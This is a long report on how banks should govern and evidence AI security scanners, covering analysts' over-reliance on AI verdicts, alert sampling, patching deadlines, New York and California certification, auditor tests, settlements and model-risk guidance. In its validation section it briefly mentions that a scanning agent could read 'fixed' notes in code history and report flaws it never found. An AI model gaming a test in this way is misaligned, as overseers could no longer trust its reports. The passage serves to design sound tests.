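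| Planted mistake | Missed by analysts who saw the verdict | Missed by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the one in the second row could easily be. Each analyst saw only one email of each kind, so the 46 and 17 per cent figures are based on 108 judgements in total. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because analysts with the agent always saw the mislabelled malicious email after the first five, while those without AI saw the emails in random order. Even so, the result is worrying for a bank that relies on people to check its "low risk" and "harmless" verdicts.

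Bono instead recommends letting the agent close the emails it judges harmless and giving people only the ones it considers malicious, because analysts mostly agree with its harmless verdicts. On the original emails, analysts working this way found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But 54 per cent of the analysts who saw a wrong harmless verdict caught the mistake, and nobody would catch it if the agent closed the email alone. A bank that adopts this arrangement needs another check to replace the analysts' review.

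Experiments on other tasks have had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's two best answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but did not meaningfully help them when the model was wrong.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results from people checking court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. The reviewers caught most of the AI's incorrect recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the errors they missed. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement in the study, so agreeing with it was usually sensible.

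These results don't necessarily conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated output varies with the task, the interface and how accountable they are for the result. The bank therefore can't assume that Bono's figure of 46 per cent applies to it.

Changing what reviewers see may reduce over-reliance on the AI, but it can also remove the AI's benefit. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its full output. Showing people two opposing outputs seemed to reduce this, but they did no better than people without help, perhaps because they ignored both outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends hiding the AI's answer until reviewers have recorded their own, requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample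 of agreements.

A bank shouldn't judge its reviewers by how often they agree with the model. An analyst who agrees 99 per cent of the time may be careless, or the model may be right that often. The bank could find out by planting a few wrong verdicts, as Bono did, and checking whether the analyst catches them.

### Sampling closed alerts

Random checks work for closed alerts as they do for closed findings, and show how often analysts close a real attack by mistake. Somebody independent investigates each sampled alert fully, without seeing the original verdict. If a share *p* of all closed alerts are misses, the probability that *n* random checks find none is

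(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. If the bank checks 300 alerts and finds no misses, it can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. One miss among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. This is manageable work, since six checks a week come to about 300 a year.

The calculation assumes that a full investigation finds every miss. If it finds only half of them, 300 checks that find no misses put the limit at about 2 per cent. Rereading the same model output may reveal very few misses, so the checker needs evidence from another source.

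A miss rate below 1 per cent may also be much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the bank closes 100,000 alerts in a year, 400 of which are real attacks, and its analysts escalate another 100 real attacks. Only 0.4 per cent of the closures are wrong, but the bank misses 80 per cent of the attacks. A random sample of 300 closures would include none of the missed attacks about 30 per cent of the time. An auditor should ask how many real attacks the bank caught as well as how many closures were correct.

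### How fast to patch

Several authorities pressed for faster action in 2026. On 21 May the New York State Department of Financial Services, which licenses many banks and insurers, published two letters about AI models that find security flaws quickly. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the department asked firms to update their risk assessments and review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. The department's rules already require firms to fix flaws in good time, starting with the riskiest.

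The letters create no new legal duties, but a bank would be unwise to ignore them. The law firm Sidley notes that the department has cited earlier letters in settlements with firms it accused of breaking its rules. In *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to use the letters as a reference point and advises firms to record why they declined any measure. For finding C, that would mean showing that the bank reconsidered its patching deadlines after May, even if it kept them.

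In an advisory, FS-ISAC calls for patching deadlines of hours or days, not weeks, depending on exposure and risk. It says banks should patch internet-facing systems first and put this work ahead of non-critical upgrades and product launches. It also calls for automated tests of every change, so it doesn't treat speed as a reason to skip testing.

On 10 June CISA issued a directive that shortens some patching deadlines for federal agencies and relaxes others. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports deadlines of three to 60 days, though some flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. The deadline depends on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal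 Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that a flaw that is not on the list can still be a priority if it is on a publicly exposed system and an automated attack could take total control. According to FedRAMP (2026), agencies must follow the deadlines from 7 December.

The directive doesn't bind banks, although CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any organisation. It also supports patching everything quickly less than its three-day deadline suggests. Paubox, which sells secure email, reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1 per cent of flaws fell within the three-day window and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. The law firm Wiley calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, and points out that it assumes a patch or other protection already exists.

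Patching too quickly is also risky, as the outages of November 2026 showed. A bank can make the trade-off explicit with rough numbers. Suppose another day of testing would cut the chance of an outage from 5 to 1 per cent, and an outage would cost $2 million. The extra day would then save an expected $80,000. If a break-in would cost $50 million, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a successful attack that day is below 0.16 per cent.

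An EPSS score of 1 per cent is about 0.03 per cent a day, and that is the chance of an attempt anywhere, not just at this bank, so testing first is clearly better. If criminals are already attacking other banks through the same flaw, the daily chance could easily exceed 0.16 per cent, and the bank should patch at once. Nobody knows the daily chance for finding A, but the bank should still write down the range it assumed, because a court considering negligence may ask how it weighed the two dangers.

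A temporary block can make the choice easier. If the bank restricts access to the payments service on the first day, finding A's exposure in CERT/CC's tree changes from "open" to "controlled", and the outcome changes from "out-of-cycle" to "scheduled". The engineers then have time to test the patch and install it on one server before the rest, provided somebody checks that the block still works.

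The bank also needs to find out whether anyone used the flaw before it was patched, since a patch doesn't remove an intruder. In urgent cases, CISA tells agencies to collect evidence before patching and to do both within 24 hours, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the guidance. Some of that evidence exists only in a computer's memory. If the bank restarts the payments service to install the patch without first copying that memory, it may never learn whether anyone got in.

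## Certifying security on the strength of AI findings

The decisions to patch finding A and close finding C each concerned a single flaw. When the invented bank certifies its security, two executives make a statement covering many systems over a year, usually without having seen any of the findings.

### What an empty list of findings supports

The bank ran scan B on 9 December 2025, and the model reported no vulnerabilities. Somebody then wrote this for the certification file:

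> An AI scan confirmed that the online banking platform has no vulnerabilities.

The scan does not support certifying the bank's security. It covered 400 components of the public website and none of the servers behind it, and the model could easily have missed a flaw among that many components. The bank also released a new build of the website a week later, which the scan did not cover.

A scan that partly failed can also produce an empty list of findings. Suppose the provider's safety filter blocked the requests for 30 components. Software that only counts findings would show zero for those 30, just as it does for components that the model examined without finding a flaw.

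The bank's evidence would support a longer statement:

> On 9 December 2025 we ran the model named in the attached record three times on build 4.12 of the platform's public website. All three runs completed all 400 components and reported no vulnerabilities. The same setup found 18 of the 20 flaws that our engineers had planted in an isolated copy. We did not scan the servers behind the website, but two engineers reviewed them by hand on 15 December. We released build 4.13 on 16 December and did not scan it before the end of the year.

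A reviewer can check every sentence of this version. It also shows a possible breach that the short version did not show, because New York requires firms to scan promptly after a material change to a system. If build 4.13 was a material change, the executives need to know that before they sign.

### New York's annual certification

The cybersecurity regulation 23 NYCRR Part 500 covers banks, insurers and other firms that need a licence from the New York State Department of Financial Services. The department's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) rewrote the certification rules in section 500.17(b). By 15 April each year, a firm must either certify that it "materially complied" with the regulation during the previous calendar year or acknowledge in writing that it did not.

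The regulation requires a firm to look for vulnerabilities in its systems and deal with them, but it doesn't require anyone to certify that the systems are free of them. A qualified person or company must carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, at least once a year. The firm must also run automated scans, review by hand any systems the scans don't cover, and fix flaws in good time, starting with the riskiest.

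Scan B is therefore better evidence for the certification than it first appears. It shows that the bank scanned the website, and a flaw found later would not by itself make the certification false. But a clean result would not help the bank if nobody had reviewed the servers behind the website.

A firm's risk assessment determines how often it must scan. In its letters of May 2026, the department asked firms to update those assessments, so a bank that still scans on an older schedule may have trouble defending that schedule.

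The firm must base its certification on data and documentation "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate such material compliance". It therefore needs enough evidence to determine correctly whether it complied and to show an examiner how it reached that conclusion. The evidence can include documents from employees and outside vendors, so a scanning company's report can be part of it.

The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer (CISO) sign the certification. If the firm has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. They use a form on the department's website, so the bank's longer statement about scan B belongs in the supporting file. The chief executive can't personally check 400 components, but can ask which systems nobody examined and how the bank knows the scanner works.

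A firm that did not materially comply must list every section it failed to meet, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and either give a timeline for fixing it or confirm that it has already been fixed. The invented bank might have to do this because of Finding C. An analyst closed the finding in March 2026, so it falls within the filing due in April 2027, and the bank knows about the attack by then.

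The regulation's definitions do not include "material", but one mistaken closure among 3,000 would probably not count as material. The bank's procedure is harder to defend, because it let analysts close any finding the model rated low without considering what the server was connected to. An examiner could reasonably doubt that the bank prioritized its riskiest flaws.

An acknowledgement gives the department a written admission, so it is not a safe harbour. But when the department sets a penalty, it must consider the firm's good faith, whether the firm gave false or misleading information, and whether its conduct was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate. If the executives seriously doubt that the bank complied, admitting the failure is usually less dangerous than signing a certification that the file contradicts.

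The firm must keep all supporting records and data for five years, in addition to the logs that section 500.06 requires. These records include what needed material improvement and what the firm did about it. For a certification filed in April 2026, the bank should keep the raw output of scan B, the list of components, and the results of the planted-flaw trial until at least April 2031.

### California's audits and the card industry's guidance

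California's cybersecurity audit regulations took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to certain businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, and the first filings are due between 2028 and 2030. The Act exempts personal information covered by federal financial-privacy law, so a bank's audit may deal mainly with data about employees and website visitors.

California requires much less of the signer than New York does. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act* explains that by 1 April a business must submit a signed certification that it completed the previous year's audit. A business with poor security could sign this truthfully, provided the audit report described its gaps in detail.

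The audit itself has to meet stricter conditions. Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026) notes that the regulations focus on whether controls work, not just on whether written policies exist. Mondaq's *Independent cybersecurity audits will be required for significant risk under CCPA* lists vulnerability scans and penetration tests among the subjects an audit covers, so an auditor could well ask about scan B.

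The auditor may be an employee but cannot help run the security programme. According to the National Law Review, the most senior internal auditor must report to an executive who has no direct responsibility for cybersecurity, and this executive must also handle the auditor's performance reviews.

The auditor's findings also "cannot rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management, according to Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026). They must rest mainly on specific evidence, such as documents, tests and interviews. Auditors may reuse an audit that the business prepared for another purpose if it meets the same conditions.

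Scan B can count as evidence or only as an assertion by management, depending on what the bank gives the auditor. If the CISO writes that "the AI found nothing", that is management's assertion, even though it describes a machine's output. The full record of the scan is a document the auditor can examine, and the planted-flaw trial is a test. Interviewing the model about whether its scan was thorough would add little, because its answer would be more unverified output.

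The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security standards for businesses that handle card payments, has addressed a different use of AI, by the outside assessors who check compliance. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) lets assessors use AI to analyse data and review documents, but not to make final decisions. The lead assessor remains responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the report.

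The council's announcement, *New Guidance Integrating Artificial Intelligence into PCI Assessments*, says assessors should also tell clients about their use of AI and get their consent. It warns of false positives and incorrect assumptions. *Revolutionizing PCI DSS Assessments*, a presentation by Fieldguide, which sells AI software to audit firms, interprets the guidance as requiring AI-generated work to meet the same standards as evidence people produce.

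California's limit and the card industry's guidance address different weaknesses, and a bank could face both. Suppose the bank's model reports no security problems on its website, and the assessor's model summarises that report as "no issues". If the assessor signs without opening the scan record, no person has examined the evidence.

### How an auditor would test scan B

In its standard AS 1105, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets out tests for judging evidence. It wrote the standard for audits of financial statements, but Loeb & Loeb's *California Privacy Regulations Requiring Cybersecurity Audits and Risk Assessments* (2025) lists the PCAOB among the bodies whose standards a California security auditor can follow. The tests also apply well to AI scans.

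Sufficiency is the amount of evidence, and an auditor needs more when the risk is higher. For a platform that holds customers' money, one clean run would not be enough. AS 1105 states that more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality. An auditor would therefore learn more from a different scanner or a penetration test than from ten more runs of the same model.

Relevance depends on the claim the auditor is testing. Scan B is relevant to build 4.12 of the website on 9 December. It is not evidence about the servers behind the website, and it is weak evidence about build 4.13 unless the auditor can see that the changes were trivial. A scan on one day also does not show that the bank scanned often enough during the rest of the year. To check that, the auditor would need the bank's schedule and the records of its other scans.

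Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how it reached the auditor. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence that passes through the bank, and an original is more reliable than a copy. A screenshot of an empty findings page is therefore weak evidence. The complete output is stronger, especially if an outside service timestamped its hash on the day of the scan.

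The PCAOB recently added a requirement that auditors assess electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed on to them. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors must understand the information's source and how the company handled it, and then either check whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. The output of a rented model plausibly fits that description. The auditor of scan B could compare the bank's saved responses with the provider's copies, if those still exist.

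Auditors must also establish that information from a company's own systems is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets a similar requirement for SOC 2 reports, which many technology companies give customers as evidence of their security. Completeness matters most when a scan finds nothing, because a component the scanner skipped also produces no findings.

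To check completeness, the auditor compares the scanner's record with a list that the scanner did not create. The system inventory that New York requires firms to maintain is a good starting point. If the inventory lists 412 components on the public website and the scan record lists 400, someone has to explain why the other 12 are missing. The auditor should also look for timeouts and refusals, and ask whether any software removed low-rated findings before the bank's staff received the results.

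Finally, the auditor can repeat the control independently, which auditors call reperformance. For scan B, the auditor can plant 20 new flaws in an isolated copy, without telling the bank's engineers where, and have the bank run its usual scan. The model doesn't need to produce the same words as before, because the scan's purpose is to find flaws.

If the scan found 11 of the 20, the auditor should doubt the bank's earlier result of 18. If the flaws were equally difficult and the detection rate had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The bank's engineers may have planted flaws that were too easy to find, perhaps without meaning to. An auditor could not discover this just by rereading the bank's report of its own trial.

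Reperformance also works for closed findings. The auditor gives a second analyst the original record, with the first analyst's decision and the model's rating hidden, and compares the two analysts' conclusions. For finding C, the second analyst would have noticed that the record didn't list the machines connected to the server, and could not have reached a sound conclusion without that list.

### What false statements have cost

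The largest recent US payments over false statements about security have come from government contractors. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can be liable without knowing for certain that a statement was false. A private person, often an employee, can bring the case on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money.

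In July 2025, Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million. The three cases from autumn 2026 in the table come from *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026), the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026), and AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026), which summarizes another Justice Department announcement.

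| Company | Payment | What it told the government or claimed | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | $9.8 million | That software on machines it sold to agencies met security standards | From 2016 to 2023, the software had vulnerabilities, and the company knowingly neglected security in designing and monitoring it |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | Payment under Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts | From 2018 to 2024, the firm knew it was not meeting the contracts' security requirements |
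| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | Payment under a Defense Department contract | From April 2020 to December 2023, one network did not meet the required federal standard, NIST SP 800-171 |
| Johnson Controls | $5 million | Payment for building products and services at several agencies | From January 2018 to August 2025, it failed to meet security duties in its contracts |

These cases were settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. ILC's parent company says it inherited the problem when it bought the firm in June 2024, fixed it by that October and admitted no liability. In the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026), the whistleblower's lawyers call the $13 million a record for a cybersecurity case, while Starks calls it one of the bigger settlements.

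Illumina's case is the closest to scan B, because it concerned a statement about the security of software. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. On that reasoning, a company can't defend an overbroad statement by pointing out that no breach occurred.

None of the four cases depended on an AI scan, but the law's definition of "knowingly" matters for anyone who relies on one. If an executive certifies "no vulnerabilities" after reading only an empty list of findings, and the scan record shows that half the platform was out of scope, the government could argue that the executive recklessly disregarded the truth. The longer statement about scan B would be a much better defence because it discloses what the bank did not examine.

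Employees exposed the problems in all four cases, and each whistleblower share was between 17 and 19 per cent of the settlement. ILC's former director of cybersecurity received $2.35 million. Former employees received $1.9 million in the Illumina case, about $850,000 in the Johnson Controls case and about $376,000 in the Honeywell case. At the invented bank, the engineer who set up scan B knows that it left out the servers and would recognise that the short version of the statement is wrong.

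The amounts are a poor guide to what a bank would pay, because they depend partly on the value of the government contracts. The invented bank's New York certification isn't a request for federal money, so the False Claims Act would apply only if the bank also did business with the government, such as by processing payments for an agency.

State regulators are the more immediate concern. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) reports that Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company Rocket bought in 2025, agreed in November 2026 to pay New York $6.75 million. The violations included weak login checks at Rocket and a four-year gap between risk assessments at Mr. Cooper, according to Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m*. The sections it lists do not include 500.17(b), so these were not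 false-certification cases. But a firm that goes four years without a risk assessment would struggle to produce the evidence a certification requires.

In August 2026 Academy Mortgage agreed to pay California $825,000 after a ransomware attack in 2023. Lee (2026), in *California penalizes Academy Mortgage over 2023 data breach*, reports that the regulators criticised its directors for failing to oversee operations properly and to conduct audits. Goodwin's *California Consent Order Highlights Cybersecurity Documentation and Vendor Oversight Risks* (2026) describes the order as one of a growing number in which state regulators have punished poor security documentation as a violation in itself. A bank that scanned its website thoroughly but kept no record of the scan could therefore be penalised even if the website had no flaws.

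## How bank supervisors expect models to be tested and governed

An auditor who tests scan B is judging one scan, but a bank examiner will also want to know why the bank trusted the scanner. For 15 years, one supervisory letter guided US banks on such questions. Regulators withdrew it in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos.

### What SR 11-7 asked for

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the letter, SR 11-7, in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. It dealt with model risk management, a bank's practices for limiting harm from models that are wrong or misused. It was written for models that estimate things like loan losses, but most of its guidance also makes sense for a security scanner.

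Bank supervisors wanted a bank to show that a model's design was sound, meaning that its method and data suited its purpose. The hypothetical bank's scanner would have struggled to meet this standard because its prompt for finding C left out the machines connected to the server.

The next step was validation, in which people independent of the developers test whether a model suits its intended use. The bank was then supposed to monitor the model for as long as it stayed in use and compare its outputs with what later happened. If a credit model predicts that 2 per cent of loans will default, the bank counts the defaults. For a scanner, the bank can check whether the scanner had reported flaws that somebody else found later.

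SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", which it defined as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. They need the right incentives, expertise and influence. The analyst who closed finding C may have had the expertise, but a long queue gave them little reason to disagree with the model, and they had no authority to change its prompt. Even a careful analyst in that job checks findings one at a time and can't challenge the model itself.

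### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies rescinded SR 11-7 and issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the handbook booklet that OCC examiners had used for model risk.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 / Bulletin 2026-13 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models in general, including vendors' products | Most useful for models behind significant business lines and operations; excludes generative and agentic AI |
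| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates | Similar, but only "complex" methods count; excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it |
| Size threshold | None in the original; the FDIC applied it mainly to banks with over $1 billion in assets | Most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones with significant model risk |
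| Legal force | Guidance, though examiners often treated it as a standard | Guidance; the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" |

Even under SR 11-7, a bank could have argued that a language model that writes findings wasn't a "model", because a finding such as "This service lets a stranger in without a password" is not a quantitative estimate. The new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

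Suppose the invented bank's security department uses a statistical program to score how unusual each login is, and a language model to decide which unusual logins are harmless. The guidance probably covers the scoring program, but it excludes the language model, even though the language model's verdicts are much harder to check.

The change in legal force is smaller than the table suggests, because since 2021 the agencies have had a regulation stating that guidance lacks the force of law. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, nevertheless found SR 11-7 to be a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That finding does not establish that SR 11-7 was binding, because the Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, defines "rule" broadly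 enough to include many statements of policy that bind nobody.

### Whether an excluded model still carries duties

A bank could read the exclusion to mean that it doesn't have to do any model-risk work on its scanner. Both the text and the direction of federal supervision support that reading. When the OCC and the FDIC issued their rule on unsafe or unsound practices, OCC head Jonathan Gould said that examiners should put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks" (Compliance Alliance, *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*). American Banker reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance.

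The opposite reading is that only one set of expectations has gone and the general duties remain. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still deal with the risks of generative AI. *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, by the accounting firm BNN, predicts that examiners will judge AI under existing expectations for information security, vendors and internal controls. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

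This reading is the stronger one, at least for security tools. The agencies' information security guidelines under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial-privacy law, tell banks to test their key security controls regularly and to have people independent of the security programme run or review the tests. If a bank falls short, its regulator can order it to submit a plan to fix the problem. These guidelines apply whether or not a tool counts as a "model". The invented bank uses its scanner's rating to decide whether anyone senior sees a flaw, so it would have difficulty arguing that the scanner isn't a key control.

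An examiner therefore probably can't criticise the bank for lacking the kind of validation report SR 26-2 describes, but can criticise it for closing 3,000 findings with the help of an untested tool.

The bank should expect examiners to ask about its use of AI. By June 2026 AI was part of every bank examination, according to an unnamed source in The Daily Record (2026), though regulators were mostly trying to understand how banks used it. In April the agencies had promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" to collect industry comments on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Publishing that request doesn't change any bank's duties, so the bank has no reason to delay testing a scanner until the consultation ends.

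### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, its first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' use of AI, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). Following an executive order published that October, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what federal law had called artificial intelligence. The term covers a simple customer chatbot, although most readers would take it to mean AI far more capable than people.

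The framework partly fills the gap that the April guidance left. The OCC explains in a footnote that Bulletin 2026-13 applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic models. The framework's examples of normal business activities include payments and fraud detection but not security scanning, though the list is not exhaustive.

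The OCC sorts sixteen components into six pillars, and some components belong to more than one. The last column lists questions an examiner might ask about the invented bank's scanner.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May its rating decide that a finding is closed? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it rates a dangerous flaw as low? |
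| Control | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human control, either "in the loop" or "on the loop" | What can the scanning agent reach, and who could misuse that access? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human control, as above; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who would notice if it began to miss more flaws? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How would the bank find flaws if the provider withdrew the model? |
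| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that these controls still work? |

Documentation and auditability, component 2.14, is in the assurance pillar, which concerns evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". Dated results from each test of the scanner and records of what analysts did with individual findings would be evidence of that, but a written policy for reviewing findings is not.

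Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains the OCC's two types of human control. A person "in the loop" reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The analyst who closed finding C was formally in the loop, but an analyst who reads the model's rating first and writes "Agree with model" may provide no more protection than the model closing the finding alone.

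The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. It suggests that banks classify each use by its consequences, how much agency they hand over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether a decision is reversible and which systems the tool may access.

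By those factors, a scanner that only adds findings to a list belongs in a low tier, because people will check what it reports. The same scanner belongs in a higher tier if its "low" rating lets an analyst close a finding without approval. The bank can reverse a closure, but it is unlikely to, because no one looks at a closed finding again. An agent that installs patches on live payment systems would rank higher still. The invented bank could use one model in all three ways, so it should assign a tier to each use rather than to the model as a whole.

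None of this is binding, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But Schroeder observes that banks usually comply closely with such guidance, so it makes sense to treat the framework as a preview of the examiner's questions. A bank that responded by writing sixteen new policies would be spending its effort on the kind of paperwork that Gould wants examiners to care less about.

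### The state examiners' playbook

The OCC supervises national banks, but the invented bank files its certification with New York, so it is presumably a state bank. The state and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC would examine it. The playbook that state regulators released on 16 September 2026 therefore matters more for this bank than the OCC's framework.

The playbook comes from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents those regulators, and is meant to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms (CSBS, 2026). It therefore covers companies that no federal banking agency examines, such as many mortgage lenders. Pape notes that it gives examiners risk tiers, questions and lists of documents. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that firms now face more concrete expectations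 for documenting their use of AI, managing its risks and protecting consumers.

Examiners may choose whether to use these tools, so two state banks could face different questions. The invented bank can still prepare for most of them with a short file on the scanner. The file should state which decisions the scanner's output is allowed to settle, which tier the bank chose and why, and how the scanner performed in its latest tests.

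### Britain, Canada and Singapore

A bank with foreign operations can't rely on the US exclusion, because other supervisors have taken a broader view of what a model is.

| Document | Firms covered | Does it reach a language model that writes security findings? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements | Probably, because a model's output can be qualitative, such as a rating of "low" | In effect since May 2024 |
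| Canada: Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, Guideline E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | In principle yes, because the definition includes AI and machine-learning methods | Published September 2025, effective 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore: Monetary Authority of Singapore, AI risk management guidelines | All financial institutions | Yes, because they cover generative AI and AI agents | Proposed November 2025, with 12 months to comply after the final version |

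An international bank would find it simpler to validate its scanner once, to the Canadian standard, than to maintain a separate, looser process for the United States.

### Validating the invented bank's scanner

Even in the United States, validation isn't entirely optional for these models. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC thinks some model-risk principles "may be instructive" for them, adapted to how often the model changes, how much its answers vary and how much the bank depends on a third party. SR 11-7's methods remain the best-developed starting point.

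The validator should not be someone who set up the scanner or who has a backlog of findings to clear. Before any test, the validator writes down what the bank uses the scanner for and what result would be good enough. Otherwise, it is easy to decide after the test that a disappointing detection rate is acceptable. The validator tests the bank's whole setup, including the prompt, the tools and any software that filters the results, because each of these can cause a missed flaw.

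Earlier, the bank planted 20 flaws in a copy of its website. That test gives little information about the bank's other systems, which use different programming languages. Suppose the validator now plants 120 flaws across the three languages the bank uses most.

| Language | Planted | Found | Detection rate | Plausible range (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 60 | 56 | 93% | 84–98% |
| Python | 40 | 34 | 85% | 70–94% |
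| COBOL | 20 | 6 | 30% | 12–54% |
| All | 120 | 96 | 80% | |

The overall rate of 80 per cent is almost meaningless, because it depends on how many flaws the validator happened to plant in each language. COBOL is an old language that still runs many banks' core systems. If half of this bank's real flaws are in COBOL, 30 per cent in Java and 20 per cent in Python, the scanner would find only about 60 per cent of them:

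0.3 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 ≈ 0.60.

With only 20 COBOL flaws, the range for that language is wide, but even its upper end is too low to rely on. Until the scanner improves, the validator should bar the bank from treating a clean result on COBOL code as evidence of security. Engineers should still be allowed to follow up any flaws the scanner reports in that code. The validator can also break the results down by type of flaw.

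Planted flaws can be artificial, so the validator should also use real flaws that the bank has since fixed. The scanner examines the code from before and after each fix. Suppose it reports the flaw in 24 of 30 old versions, but for eight of those 24 it also reports the flaw in the repaired version. In those eight cases it may have flagged suspicious-looking code without distinguishing the flawed version from the repaired one, so the bank can be confident of only 16 real detections.

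Before the test, the validator has to remove any record of the answers. A bank's code repository usually keeps a history of changes, and an agent that reads "fixed login bypass" there can report the flaw without having found it. Past flaws are also a biased sample because they include only the ones somebody found. A good score on them is weak evidence that the agent can find flaws that are harder to spot.

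None of these tests would have exposed the problem behind finding C, because the scanner found that flaw but rated it wrongly. To test ratings, the validator could take 40 old flaws that engineers with full knowledge of the systems had judged highly dangerous, and have the scanner rate each one with and without a list of connected machines in the prompt. If the scanner rates ten of them low without the list and three with it, the bank should add the list to the prompt. Three in 40 is still too many for the bank to close a finding based on a low rating alone.

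### Comparing the scanner with what others find

Once the scanner is in use, penetration testers and outside researchers will find flaws too, and the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the scanner has found 60 real flaws in a system. Penetration testers who haven't seen its results find 25, of which 15 are also on the scanner's list. The scanner thus caught 15 of the testers' 25, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all the flaws, the total is

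60 × 25 / 15 = 100.

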